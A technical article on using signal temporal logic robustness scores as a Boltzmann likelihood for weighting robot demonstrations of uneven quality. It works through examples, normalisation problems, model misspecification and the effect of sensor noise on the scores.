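# Signal temporal logic robustness as a likelihood for learning from demonstrations of uneven quality

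## Signal temporal logic, robustness and imperfect demonstrations

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time, such as "always stay 0.5 m from the obstacle". Every STL formula has a numerical score, called its robustness or margin, which is positive when a recorded motion meets the requirement and negative when the motion breaks it. The size of the score indicates how far the motion is from the boundary between the two. The idea comes from the testing of control systems and analogue circuits. Robotics researchers have since used it to decide how much a robot should rely on the people who teach it by example.

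Suppose a robot has six recordings of people steering it around an obstacle to a goal. Two are careful, two reach the goal by a wandering route, one clips the obstacle, and one ends halfway because the operator gave up. A robot that imitates all six equally will learn to clip obstacles some of the time. Someone could grade the recordings by hand, but Sagheb and Losey (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* that grading is slow and subjective, and that a dataset may hold thousands of demonstrations that nobody can record again. A formula that scores each recording automatically would remove most of that work, provided the score reflects what the robot should learn.

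### From demonstrations to rewards

A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of states, and often of actions, from which a robot learns a task. The main advantage of using demonstrations is that the designer doesn't have to write a reward function, the rule that scores how good each outcome is. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) introduced the LfD-STL framework for ranking demonstrations by robustness. They note that even experts struggle to write rewards for tasks with several goals or with goals in sequence. They also note that a demonstration covers only one way of doing the task from one starting point, and doesn't explicitly state what would be unsafe.

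The simplest use of demonstrations is behaviour cloning, in which a supervised learner fits the demonstrator's action in each state and so copies the demonstrator's mistakes too. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour. The robot then optimises that reward, perhaps in places the demonstrator never visited. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and identified its main difficulty: any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal.

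Choosing among the candidates takes an assumption about how people's behaviour depends on what they want. The most common one is the Boltzmann model:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β · score(τ))

Here τ is a trajectory, the score is the reward the person presumably pursues, and β is the rationality constant. Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the trajectories the person could have produced turns it into a probability. At β = 0 people choose uniformly at random, and as β grows without limit their choices approach perfection, which is why Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give β that name in *Human irrationality*. For values of β between these extremes, a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its score. A trajectory that scores one unit higher is about 2.7 times as probable at β = 1 and about 20 times as probable at β = 3.

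Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the exponential form for data they knew to be messy, the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They wanted a probability distribution over routes whose average features (miles of interstate, number of hard left turns and so on) matched those of the routes the drivers took. Many distributions meet this condition, so they chose the one with maximum entropy, which builds in no preference beyond the match. That distribution is exponential in the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, reach the same form by describing a person who settles for a choice within some tolerance of the best. A wider tolerance gives a smaller β.

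Jeon and colleagues also spell out the inference. They treat a demonstration as a choice from the set of all possible trajectories, and Bayes' rule converts the choice into a belief about the reward:

P(reward | τ) ∝ P(τ | reward) · P(reward)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood. A method that puts an STL score in the exponent of the Boltzmann model uses robustness as a likelihood.

The Boltzmann model suits data of uneven quality because it makes a poor demonstration improbable but not impossible under the true reward, so a few of them need not overturn the inference. But the model assumes that errors are independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a commuter with three routes to work, of which B is the best. For four days the commuter takes A. If the reward is known, the Boltzmann model still gives B a high probability on the fifth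 day, because it treats each trip as a separate draw and cannot represent a habit.

Bobu and colleagues (2020) describe another oddity in *LESS is More*. If one path leads left and one equally good path leads right, each has a probability of 0.5. Adding two more equally good paths on the right lowers the probability of going left to 0.25, though nobody's preferences have changed. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), the standard behavioural models all in effect assume that people are noisily optimal, so they will describe people wrongly in most situations.

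### The language and its score

In inverse reinforcement learning the score in the exponent is the unknown. STL supplies a score that a designer can write down in advance.

A formula starts from predicates, which are inequalities of the form f(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the value of the signal at time t. "Clearance minus 0.5 is at least 0" is a predicate. The rest of the grammar builds larger formulas out of smaller ones, their subformulas:

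φ ::= f(x) ≥ 0 | not φ | φ and φ | always[a,b] φ | eventually[a,b] φ | φ until[a,b] φ

The interval [a,b] runs from a to b time units after the current moment. "Or" doesn't need a separate rule, since "φ or ψ" means the same as "not (not φ and not ψ)". "Always" and "eventually" could also be omitted, because both can be defined using "until" and "not".

One could stop at true and false. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, object that a yes-or-no answer loses too much when the signals are physical. For the requirement x ≤ c, it lumps together a signal that exceeds c by a hair and one that exceeds it enormously, although noise or a small modelling error could account for the first. Building on Fainekos and Pappas (2009), whose *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* treats a closely related logic, they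 compute a number by the same recursion that decides truth. With ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t, the rules are these:

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | the inequality is true at t | f(x(t)) |
| not φ | φ fails at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both hold at t | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds at t | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
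| always[a,b] φ | φ holds at every time from t+a to t+b | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over those times |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds at some time from t+a to t+b | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over those times |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ holds from t up to t′ | maximum over t′ of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′ |

The minimum scores a conjunction by its worst part and an "always" by its worst moment. The maximum scores an "or" by its best part and an "eventually" by its best moment, so one success is enough. Current robot-learning work such as *Video2STL* (2026) still uses these definitions. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) adds positive weights to the operators. The weights in this version, called weighted STL, change the size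 of the score but never its sign.

The robustness score ρ is sound, meaning that the signal satisfies the formula if ρ is above zero and violates it if ρ is below zero. Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017), in *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data*, call zero a borderline case in which the score alone does not determine whether the signal satisfies the formula. For example, when x is exactly 0, the predicate x ≥ 0 is true and its negation is false, yet both have robustness 0. Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfaction, which is correct for the predicate but wrong for its negation.

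Fainekos and Pappas define the robustness degree of a satisfying signal as its distance from the set of all signals that violate the formula, where the distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. In their example, a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals both obey this rule, but one only just does, and a little bounded noise makes it fail. The recursion in the table never overestimates the distance to violation when each predicate's score is itself a distance, but it can be too low. For example, "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 1" is true of every number, so no disturbance could break it, yet the recursion returns only 0.5 at x = 0.5. If the score is r, changing the value of every predicate function f by less than |r| at every moment cannot change whether the signal satisfies the formula.

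### A trajectory of five steps

Let a robot's task be "always keep 0.5 m from the obstacle and eventually come within 0.2 m of the goal", over time steps 0 to 4. Write c for the clearance from the obstacle and g for the distance to the goal, both in metres. The formula is

always[0,4] (c − 0.5 ≥ 0) and eventually[0,4] (0.2 − g ≥ 0)

and one demonstration runs as follows.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
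|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance c | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Distance to goal g | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| c − 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 − g | −2.7 | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the third row, 0.2, which the robot reaches at step 2 as it passes the obstacle. "Eventually" takes the maximum of the fourth row, 0.1, which occurs at the last step. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the demonstration satisfies the formula with robustness 0.1.

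Only one of the ten predicate values, 0.2 − g at step 4, determines that result. The obstacle doesn't affect it as long as the robot stays at least 0.6 m away. The goal requirement also limits the total score to 0.2, the value when the robot stops exactly on the goal, and extra clearance can't raise it further.

### Ways of falling short

People produce flawed demonstrations for many reasons. Sagheb and Losey, who had people teach a robot arm to play air hockey, mention missed pucks, wrong joystick buttons and convoluted paths, and attribute them to hard tasks, inattention and awkward controls. Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, list recordings that are suboptimal, noisy, incomplete or in violation of the specification. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from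 Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) adds motions that the robot's body cannot perform, a flaw that an STL score won't reflect unless the formula includes the robot's limits. Demonstrators may also exaggerate, meaning that they leave a larger margin than they want in ordinary performance, for example by swinging very wide of an obstacle to make sure the learner notices it.

These flaws affect the score in quite different ways, as variants of the five-step demonstration show.

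| Variant | Obstacle margin | Goal margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Noise: the sensors read c as 0.65 at step 2 and g as 0.15 at step 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Inefficiency: the robot idles for five steps at the start, with the time windows lengthened to match | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Violation: the robot passes 0.4 m from the obstacle at step 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
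| Incompleteness: the recording stops after step 3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Exaggeration: the robot never comes nearer than 1.4 m to the obstacle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Robustness was designed to handle noise. Any error below 0.1 m in the two distances does not change whether the original demonstration satisfies the formula. Inefficiency does not lower the score unless the formula contains a deadline, and then it can dominate the score. Under the original limit of four steps, the idling robot would still be at its starting point, and the recording would score −2.7, far worse than the one that passes too close to the obstacle.

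The incomplete recording also ranks below the unsafe one, an order few teachers would endorse. This order depends on the choice of units. If the clearance is measured in centimetres and the goal distance in metres, the unsafe recording drops to −10 while the incomplete one stays at −0.5. Changing the units does not change which motions satisfy the formula. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) encountered this dependence in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, when they used robustness to classify signals. They concluded that there is no ground truth for the size of the robustness score, and designed a measure of prediction error that stays the same when the whole score is rescaled.

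Exaggeration leaves the combined score at 0.1, because the goal requirement still has the smallest margin. The obstacle margin, however, rises from 0.2 to 0.9, so a method that looks at each subformula separately will rate this demonstration the best of the set at avoiding obstacles. Exaggeration also will not average out the way random error might. Sagheb and Losey model a demonstrated action as the ideal action plus an error from an unknown distribution, and for a teacher who always swings wide, that error points the same way every time.

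A margin measures how far a motion is from breaking a requirement. Putting it in the exponent of the Boltzmann model adds the assumption that the demonstrator prefers larger margins and departs from that preference only by chance. This may be true of a nervous pilot near a cliff. But someone who has to stay at least 0.5 m from an obstacle may regard 0.7 m and 1.9 m as equally acceptable, or may find 1.9 m a waste of time. For that person, a larger margin is not evidence of a better demonstration.

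## What robustness implies when it is used as a likelihood

With an STL score in its exponent, the Boltzmann model becomes

P(τ | φ, w) = exp(β · ρ(φ, w, τ)) / Z(φ, w)

Here φ is the formula, w stands for any weights on its subformulas, and ρ is the robustness of the whole trajectory τ. The normaliser Z sums exp(β · ρ) over every trajectory the demonstrator could have produced.

Engineers usually treat the size of the robustness score as a measure of how strongly a signal satisfies or violates the formula, as *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) does. The harm in also treating it as a measure of a person's preference depends on what the learner is meant to infer.

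### Three uses of the model

Suppose first that the designer has fixed the formula and the weights, and that all the demonstrations come from the same scene, so Z is the same for each. A learner that weights each recording in proportion to exp(β · ρ) can then ignore Z, because it cancels when the recordings' weights are normalized to sum to one. The designer has already decided what the demonstrator wanted, and the weighting favors recordings that fit that decision, so this is not strictly inference.

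The goal may instead be to infer the formula, for example the clearance that people are trying to keep. The normalizing constant Z changes with the formula, so comparing two formulas fairly on the same data requires both values of Z. The same holds when the requirements are known and the goal is to infer how much each one matters.

No published method seems to fit this exact model, with STL robustness in the exponent and a sum over trajectories in the denominator, though one may exist under another name. The closest is *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), which computes the likelihood of the demonstrations under each candidate specification. It extends an earlier maximum-entropy method to handle demonstrators who react to chance events during the task. But its specifications are yes-or-no properties, so satisfying one by a wider margin does not make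 a trajectory more likely.

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, also use Bayes' rule without margins. They work in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL built on true-or-false propositions. The true likelihood depends on the task's physics and the demonstrator's habits, and they know neither, so they use a proxy. If a demonstration satisfies a formula with N required clauses, its likelihood under that formula is proportional to 2^N. If it does not, the likelihood is a small constant ε. Each extra clause that the data satisfy therefore doubles the odds in favour of a formula.

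Other methods use only the exponential form. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) pass the weights of their requirements through a softmax, which they justify by citing earlier behaviour models in which performance varies exponentially. The softmax normalises over requirements rather than trajectories, so it yields a set of weights and doesn't give the probability of a demonstration.

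Some recent work uses no demonstrator likelihood. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, look for the shortest formula that agrees with the data. They treat each recording as a group of possible recordings that differ from it in at most k propositions, and require at least one of the group to fit the formula.

The difficulty of computing Z probably explains part of the gap. Maximum-entropy methods usually compute it by working backwards through time, which is easy when the reward is a sum of rewards per step. Robustness is a minimum or maximum over the whole trajectory, so this approach does not apply directly.

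### The pull towards large margins

The tilt has a simple form when the margins in a dataset follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Multiplying that distribution by exp(βr), where r is the margin, gives

exp(−(r − m)² / 2v) · exp(βr) = constant · exp(−(r − (m + βv))² / 2v)

The result is again a normal distribution with variance v, but its mean moves from m to m + βv, so the shift grows with the variance. For example, two groups of demonstrators might both leave an average margin of 0.3 m. If β is 2 per metre, weighting moves the mean to 0.32 m for a group whose margins have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and to 0.8 m for a group with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. For distributions that are not normal, the shift is still approximately βv when β is small.

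People use robustness weighting because their demonstrations are uneven, and it has the strongest effect on uneven data. This helps when the small margins are mistakes but hurts when the spread comes from a few people who leave very large margins.

Three demonstrations are enough to see the effect. The requirement is a clearance of 0.5 m, and the demonstrators leave 0.6, 0.8 and 2.5 m, so their margins are 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0 m. With β = 2, the weights depend heavily on how the score treats large margins:

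| Score in the exponent | Weight of 0.6 m | Weight of 0.8 m | Weight of 2.5 m | Weighted mean clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2% | 3% | 95% | 2.41 m |
| tanh of the margin | 12% | 18% | 70% | 1.96 m |
| Margin capped at 0.3 m | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 1.39 m |
| Satisfied or not | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.30 m |

With the raw margin, the robot learns almost entirely from the person who stayed 2.5 m away. The three demonstrations now have an effective sample size of about 1.1, by the usual measure (one divided by the sum of the squared weights).

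The exponential also penalizes small violations too lightly. At β = 2, a demonstration that meets the requirement with a margin of 0.1 m gets only 1.5 times the weight of one that violates it by 0.1 m. A demonstration with a margin of 2.0 m gets 30 times the weight of one with a margin of 0.3 m, although both are acceptable. Raising β penalizes the violation more, but it also widens the gap between the two acceptable demonstrations.

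Because tanh flattens out for large inputs, the margin at which it stops separating demonstrations depends on the units. With margins of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0 metres, it still separates 0.3 from 2.0. In centimetres the same margins are 10, 30 and 200, tanh is practically 1 for all of them, and the weights are practically equal. Puranic and colleagues rescale robustness to a fixed range so that they can compare distance requirements with acceleration requirements, and they assume that the designer knows the bounds in advance. Rescaling alone does not create a cap, because if the upper bound is the largest margin anyone can achieve, the widest swing still gets the top score.

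Even in the last row of the table, the mean clearance is 1.3 m, well above what two of the three people chose. Ignoring the size of the margin stops the learner from rewarding exaggeration, but the exaggerated recording is still a third of the data.

### Loose thresholds and missing thresholds

Suppose the learner must also infer the required clearance d from the same three demonstrations. Each margin is the demonstrated clearance c minus d. If the learner leaves out Z and multiplies together the three values of exp(β(c − d)), then reducing d from 0.5 m to zero makes the product about 20 times larger. Requiring a clearance of at least −100 m, which every trajectory satisfies, makes it larger still. The product keeps growing without bound as d decreases, so no value of d maximizes it.

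Restoring Z removes this preference, but it also removes the threshold:

exp(β(c − d)) / Σ exp(β(c′ − d)) = exp(βc) / Σ exp(βc′)

The sum runs over the clearances c′ of all possible trajectories. The factor exp(−βd) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. It also cancels for "always" and "eventually", because subtracting a constant from the value at every moment subtracts the same constant from the minimum and the maximum. The model therefore predicts the same behavior for a person who needs 0.5 m of clearance and a person who needs 5 m, so we cannot distinguish them with any amount of data.

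The threshold d affects the likelihood again once the score is no longer linear in the clearance c. With a cap k, for example, the score is min(c − d, k), which equals min(c, d + k) − d. Z cancels the last term, so the data can identify only the sum d + k, the clearance beyond which extra room stops mattering to the demonstrator. Separating the required clearance d from the surplus k takes outside knowledge of one of them. A second requirement can also help, because d then determines when the obstacle margin is the smaller of the two.

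If the score is 1 for satisfaction and 0 for violation, the normalised model instead favours strict formulas. A strict formula admits fewer trajectories, so each one that satisfies it gets a larger share of the probability. If the possible clearances are spread evenly from 0 to 3 m and β = 2, the likelihood of the three demonstrations peaks at d = 0.6 m, the smallest clearance among them. The doubling rule of Shah and colleagues roughly reproduces this effect by counting clauses instead of trajectories.

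Leaving out Z also distorts the inferred weights. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the margins of several requirements, with weights that add up to one. Without Z, the best fit puts all the weight on the requirement with the largest margin. For a robot crossing an empty car park, that would be obstacle avoidance. With Z, the likelihood depends on how the demonstration's score compares with those of the alternatives, so a margin that they all share cancels out.

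### Tightness instead of margin

Jha, Tiwari and colleagues encountered the drift towards loose thresholds in *TeLEx* (2017), while learning STL formulas from recordings of correct behaviour only. Nothing in such recordings stops the drift. When a dataset also contains labelled examples of undesired behaviour, as in the work of Li and colleagues, a threshold that is too loose can be detected because the formula accepts those examples.

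One published example is a car that slows down in a turn. The formula requires the speed to fall to α or below within six seconds of the steering angle reaching 0.2, and the learner must find α. In the recording, the speed falls to 8. The formula's robustness is 0 at α = 8, 2 at α = 10 and 992 at α = 1000, so a learner that maximises robustness will choose 1000 from these values, although that limit is too loose to be useful.

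One could minimise the absolute value of the robustness instead. Jha and colleagues give two reasons against it. The absolute value has a corner at zero, which hampers optimisers that follow gradients, and a value close to zero may belong to a formula that the data just barely violate. They therefore replace the margin r of each predicate with a smooth function that peaks slightly above zero:

T(r) = 1 / (r + exp(−s·r)) − exp(−r)

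The constant s sets how sharp the peak is. At s = 10 the function is 0 at r = 0, rises to about 2.2 near r = 0.24, and falls to 0.36 at r = 2. It is negative whenever r is negative. Further factors favour long time windows for "always" and short ones for "eventually". Jha and colleagues prove that the combined score is non-negative exactly when the recording satisfies the formula.

The user gives TeLEx a template with blanks, and TeLEx fills them so that the lowest score among the recordings is as high as possible. On 221 seconds of driving data, it found that the speed stayed below 22.01 whenever the steering angle exceeded 0.2 in either direction, with a margin of only 0.004. Because the scoring function is smooth, the search could use gradients, and it ran 30 to 100 times faster than one that did not.

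Applied to the three clearances, treated as one-step recordings, the same criterion with s = 10 gives a threshold of about 0.57 m. The person who stayed 2.5 m away cannot lower this threshold, but a careless demonstrator can, because the formula has to hold for every recording. A single pass at 0.1 m would bring the threshold below 0.1 m. TeLEx therefore resists exaggerated margins but has no protection against violations, which is nearly the opposite of what happens when demonstrations are weighted by the margin.

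A tight formula may also describe something nobody intended. In another test, Jha and colleagues simulated two guards on a 10-by-10 grid, each of whom walks to the nearest intruder. TeLEx inferred that the guards always stayed at least 4.998 apart, which was true, but they had not been programmed to keep their distance. The result also depends on the templates. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) ran TeLEx with handwritten bounding-box templates on 20 trajectories, ten on each side of an obstacle. Any single box that contains all 20 also covers the obstacle between the two groups.

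In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) object that tightness ignores why the demonstrator moved that way. In their toy task, the demonstrator takes the shortest path to a goal but must visit a box on the way. The learner is given this information and has to find the edges of the box. Repeated runs of TeLEx returned different boxes, all tight, and the method had no way to choose among them.

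Their own method assumes that the demonstrator approximately minimises some cost, such as path length, while obeying the formula. A bend in the path raises the cost, so some requirement must explain it, and this inference let them recover the box. They can also reject a candidate formula if they find a trajectory that satisfies it at a much lower cost, since a sensible demonstrator would have taken it. In a test with two human demonstrations in virtual reality, they allowed costs up to 1.7 times the optimum and still recovered the correct formula for filling, grasping and delivering a cup.

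This assumption treats extra margin as something demonstrators avoid, whereas the robustness likelihood treats it as a sign of a better demonstration. Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022), in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, make a similar assumption about time, which they call "no excessive effort". They count every shortened version of a successful demonstration as a failure, because the user would have stopped earlier if that had been enough. Both assumptions suit people who demonstrate tasks efficiently. Someone who leaves 0.2 m more than the required 0.5 m will lead Chou and colleagues' method towards a requirement of 0.7 m, and someone who exaggerates the margin will cause a larger error.

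### When the demonstrator does not fit the model

Mathematical work on wrong models of demonstrators helps to locate the error that arises if the demonstrator wants enough margin and no more. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines when a learner with unlimited data still infers a reward equivalent to the true one, even though it assumes one model of behaviour and the person follows another.

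They prove two results for a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model. The learner is guaranteed to recover the right optimal behaviour only if the person chooses the best actions most often, whatever the reward. (The proof also requires every action to have positive probability, a condition they expect most practical algorithms can do without.) The learner is guaranteed to recover the full ranking of behaviours only if the person is a Boltzmann chooser and the learner is wrong about nothing except β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this limit and adds that the true β may vary with the reward in any way.

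These theorems concern rewards earned step by step, while robustness belongs to a whole trajectory. They still apply if we treat choosing a trajectory as choosing one action from a finite list. The theorems also assume that the learner can consider any reward function. Such a learner can model a person who wants only enough margin, because it will give 0.7 m and 1.9 m equal rewards when the person picks them equally often.

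A learner whose reward must be β times the margin has no such freedom. Suppose again that the possible clearances run evenly from 0 to 3 m, and that the person chooses evenly among those from 0.5 m upwards and never goes below. The best-fitting β is about 0.34 per metre. The fitted model then predicts that the person will break the requirement about one time in ten, though they never do, and it ranks 3 m as the best clearance, though the person does not prefer it. The learner has given too little weight to meeting the limit and too much to clearance beyond it. This error comes more from making the exponent linear in the margin than from the Boltzmann model.

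People who exaggerate when they teach are a harder case, because the choice they make most often is not the one they want the robot to make. This violates Skalse and Abate's condition for recovering optimal behaviour. The learner needs a different model of the person, since a more flexible reward function cannot fix the problem.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a small error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. For example, a person with a very faint preference for wide berths and a person with a very faint preference for narrow ones behave almost identically, so a tiny disturbance in the data can reverse the conclusion. The paper also shows that an arbitrarily small mistake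 about how the person discounts the future can produce a large error, but this has little bearing here because robustness involves no discounting.

Skalse and Abate also discuss an analysis by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), which measures the error as the ordinary distance between two reward functions. They object that two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank all behaviours in opposite orders. They add that many of the earlier results assume strong log-concavity, a condition on the shape of the model, without showing that it usually holds.

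All of these are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of them. A fixed STL formula is a severe restriction. It rules out many wrong rewards, but also the right one if the person's real preference levels off and the formula's score does not.

The normaliser Z also assumes a set of options that the person could have chosen from. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan in which getting this set wrong was catastrophic in some cases. In a corridor, for example, 0.7 m may be the largest clearance available. If Z includes detours that the walls rule out, a person who walked exactly down the middle will look careless.

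### Where more margin is better

The straight line is defensible when risk falls steadily with distance. For a drone in gusty wind, there is no clearance at which the danger suddenly ends. Sensor error strengthens the case, because a recorded margin of 2 cm may hide a violation. Other requirements can also limit the preference for larger clearances. As Puranic and colleagues observe, staying as far as possible from obstacles may delay the robot's arrival, so a deadline in the formula limits the benefit of extra clearance.

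But if risk falls steadily as the margin grows, a larger margin is better, though the exponent need not rise linearly with it. Suppose the chance of a collision is exp(−5r) for a margin of r metres. It is then 61% at 0.1 m, 22% at 0.3 m and 0.005% at 2.0 m. If a collision counts as a loss of 1 and the negative expected loss replaces the margin in the exponent, then at β = 2 the three demonstrations get weights of about 15, 33 and 52%. The widest swing still gets the most weight, but its lead is much smaller than before.

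If a collision counts as a loss of 10, the same calculation gives the widest swing 99% of the weight, slightly more than the raw margin did. That may be correct for a drone near a crowd. But the curve flattens at larger distances, so a fourth demonstration with a margin of 1.5 m would get almost the same weight as the one with 2.0 m, whereas the raw margin would give the 2.0 m demonstration 2.7 times as much. A designer with even a rough idea of how risk falls with distance can put that curve in the exponent instead of the margin.

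## How noise and the choice of robustness measure change the score

Any curve a designer puts in the exponent takes a recorded margin as its input, and recordings contain errors. Robustness comes with a guarantee against such errors, but the guarantee covers only the sign of the score, not how it ranks demonstrations.

### What the guarantee protects

Suppose an error changes every predicate value by at most ε. The minimum and maximum of those values then also change by at most ε, and negation only flips the sign. The recursion for robustness uses only these three operations, so the score of the whole formula changes by at most ε, however many subformulas and time steps it has. Errors smaller than the margin therefore can't change whether a demonstration satisfies the formula.

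Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, prove a general version by the same induction. They assume only that each predicate value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the signal. If that multiple is 10, an error of 0.01 in the signal can change the score by up to 0.1.

The guarantee covers errors in the recorded values, but not pushes on the robot itself, whose effects can build up. A steady drift of 0.05 m/s carries a robot 0.25 m off its path in five seconds, which is more than a 0.2 m margin allows. Das and colleagues call the largest disturbance a system can tolerate from a given starting point its resilience, and they need the system's equations of motion to compute a lower bound on it.

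Noise can change the ranking of demonstrations even when it doesn't change the sign of their scores. If errors can reach ε = 0.1 m, two demonstrations with true margins of 0.35 and 0.25 m may score 0.25 and 0.35 m. Both still satisfy the formula, but their order is reversed. The order is guaranteed to be correct only if the scores differ by more than 2ε. In the Boltzmann model, an error of 0.1 m changes a demonstration's weight by a factor of up to 1.2 at β = 2, and up to 7.4 at β = 20.

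### Why long recordings score lower

The score for "always" is the lowest reading, which is usually one that noise has pushed down, and errors in opposite directions don't cancel as they would in an average. If the true margin is constant and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the score falls below the true margin by an average of 1.54 standard deviations for 10 readings, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The score for "eventually" is the highest reading, so noise raises it by the same amounts.

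This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the only requirement is not to touch the obstacle, so the margin equals the clearance, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m. A person who keeps 0.5 m away over 1,000 readings scores about 0.18 on average, while one who keeps 0.4 m away over 10 readings scores about 0.25. The person who stayed closer scores higher about 85% of the time. The two motions may have lasted equally long, with one logged at a higher rate.

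For "eventually", a robot that waits 0.1 m outside the goal region for 100 readings has a true margin of −0.1 m but scores about +0.15, so a failure is scored as a success. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because some measurement errors exceed 0.1 m.

The bias is smaller when the clearance varies. In the five-step demonstration, the robot is close to the obstacle only at step 2, and the same noise lowers the obstacle margin by about 1 cm on average. The bias is also smaller when errors at neighbouring moments are similar, as they tend to be. If 1,000 readings contain only 50 independent errors, the expected drop is about 2.25 standard deviations. A sensor that always reads 5 cm short does not change the ranking, since it shifts every clearance equally.

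One remedy is to average the readings in short blocks before scoring them. With blocks of ten, the 1,000-reading demonstration scores about 0.42 instead of 0.18. However, averaging can hide a real violation that lasts only one reading. If the variation comes from the person's hand shaking, the robot really did come that close to the obstacle. The minimum then describes the danger correctly but still understates the clearance the person was aiming for.

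Nenzi and colleagues learn formulas from noisy recordings that experts have labelled good or bad. They score each formula by taking the difference between the two groups' average robustness and dividing it by the sum of their standard deviations. A bias that affects both groups equally cancels in the difference, and the division penalises formulas whose robustness varies widely within a group.

### What the minimum hides

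Suppose one robot passes two obstacles with 0.2 m to spare at each, while another has 0.2 m to spare at the first and 5 m at the second. The minimum margin is 0.2 m for both, so they get the same score. In *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020) distinguish two causes of such ties, which are locality, where the score depends on the signal at a single instant, and masking, where only the most extreme part of the formula contributes.

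Masking is a nuisance for learning algorithms because an algorithm may do better on one requirement without changing the score. It is partly useful for judging demonstrators because it also hides exaggeration, but it can hide differences that any teacher would care about. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that leaves its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. A trajectory that returns to the lane gets the same lane-keeping score as one that doesn't, because their largest deviations are equal.

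The minimum and maximum are still the most common choice in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

### Replacing the minimum

Several other measures use more of the recording. The table shows their scores for the two robots and for 1,000 readings of a constant 0.5 m margin with noise of 0.1 m. The formulas are for "and" and "always" when all n margins are positive.

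| Measure | Formula | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 5) | Noisy 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min xᵢ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Smooth minimum, k = 10 | −(1/k) · ln Σ exp(−k·xᵢ) | 0.13 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | (Π (1 + xᵢ))^(1/n) − 1 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | (Π xᵢ)^(1/n) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Plain average | (1/n) · Σ xᵢ | 0.20 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | Σ xᵢuᵢ / Σ uᵢ, where uᵢ = exp(−ν(xᵢ − min)/min) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

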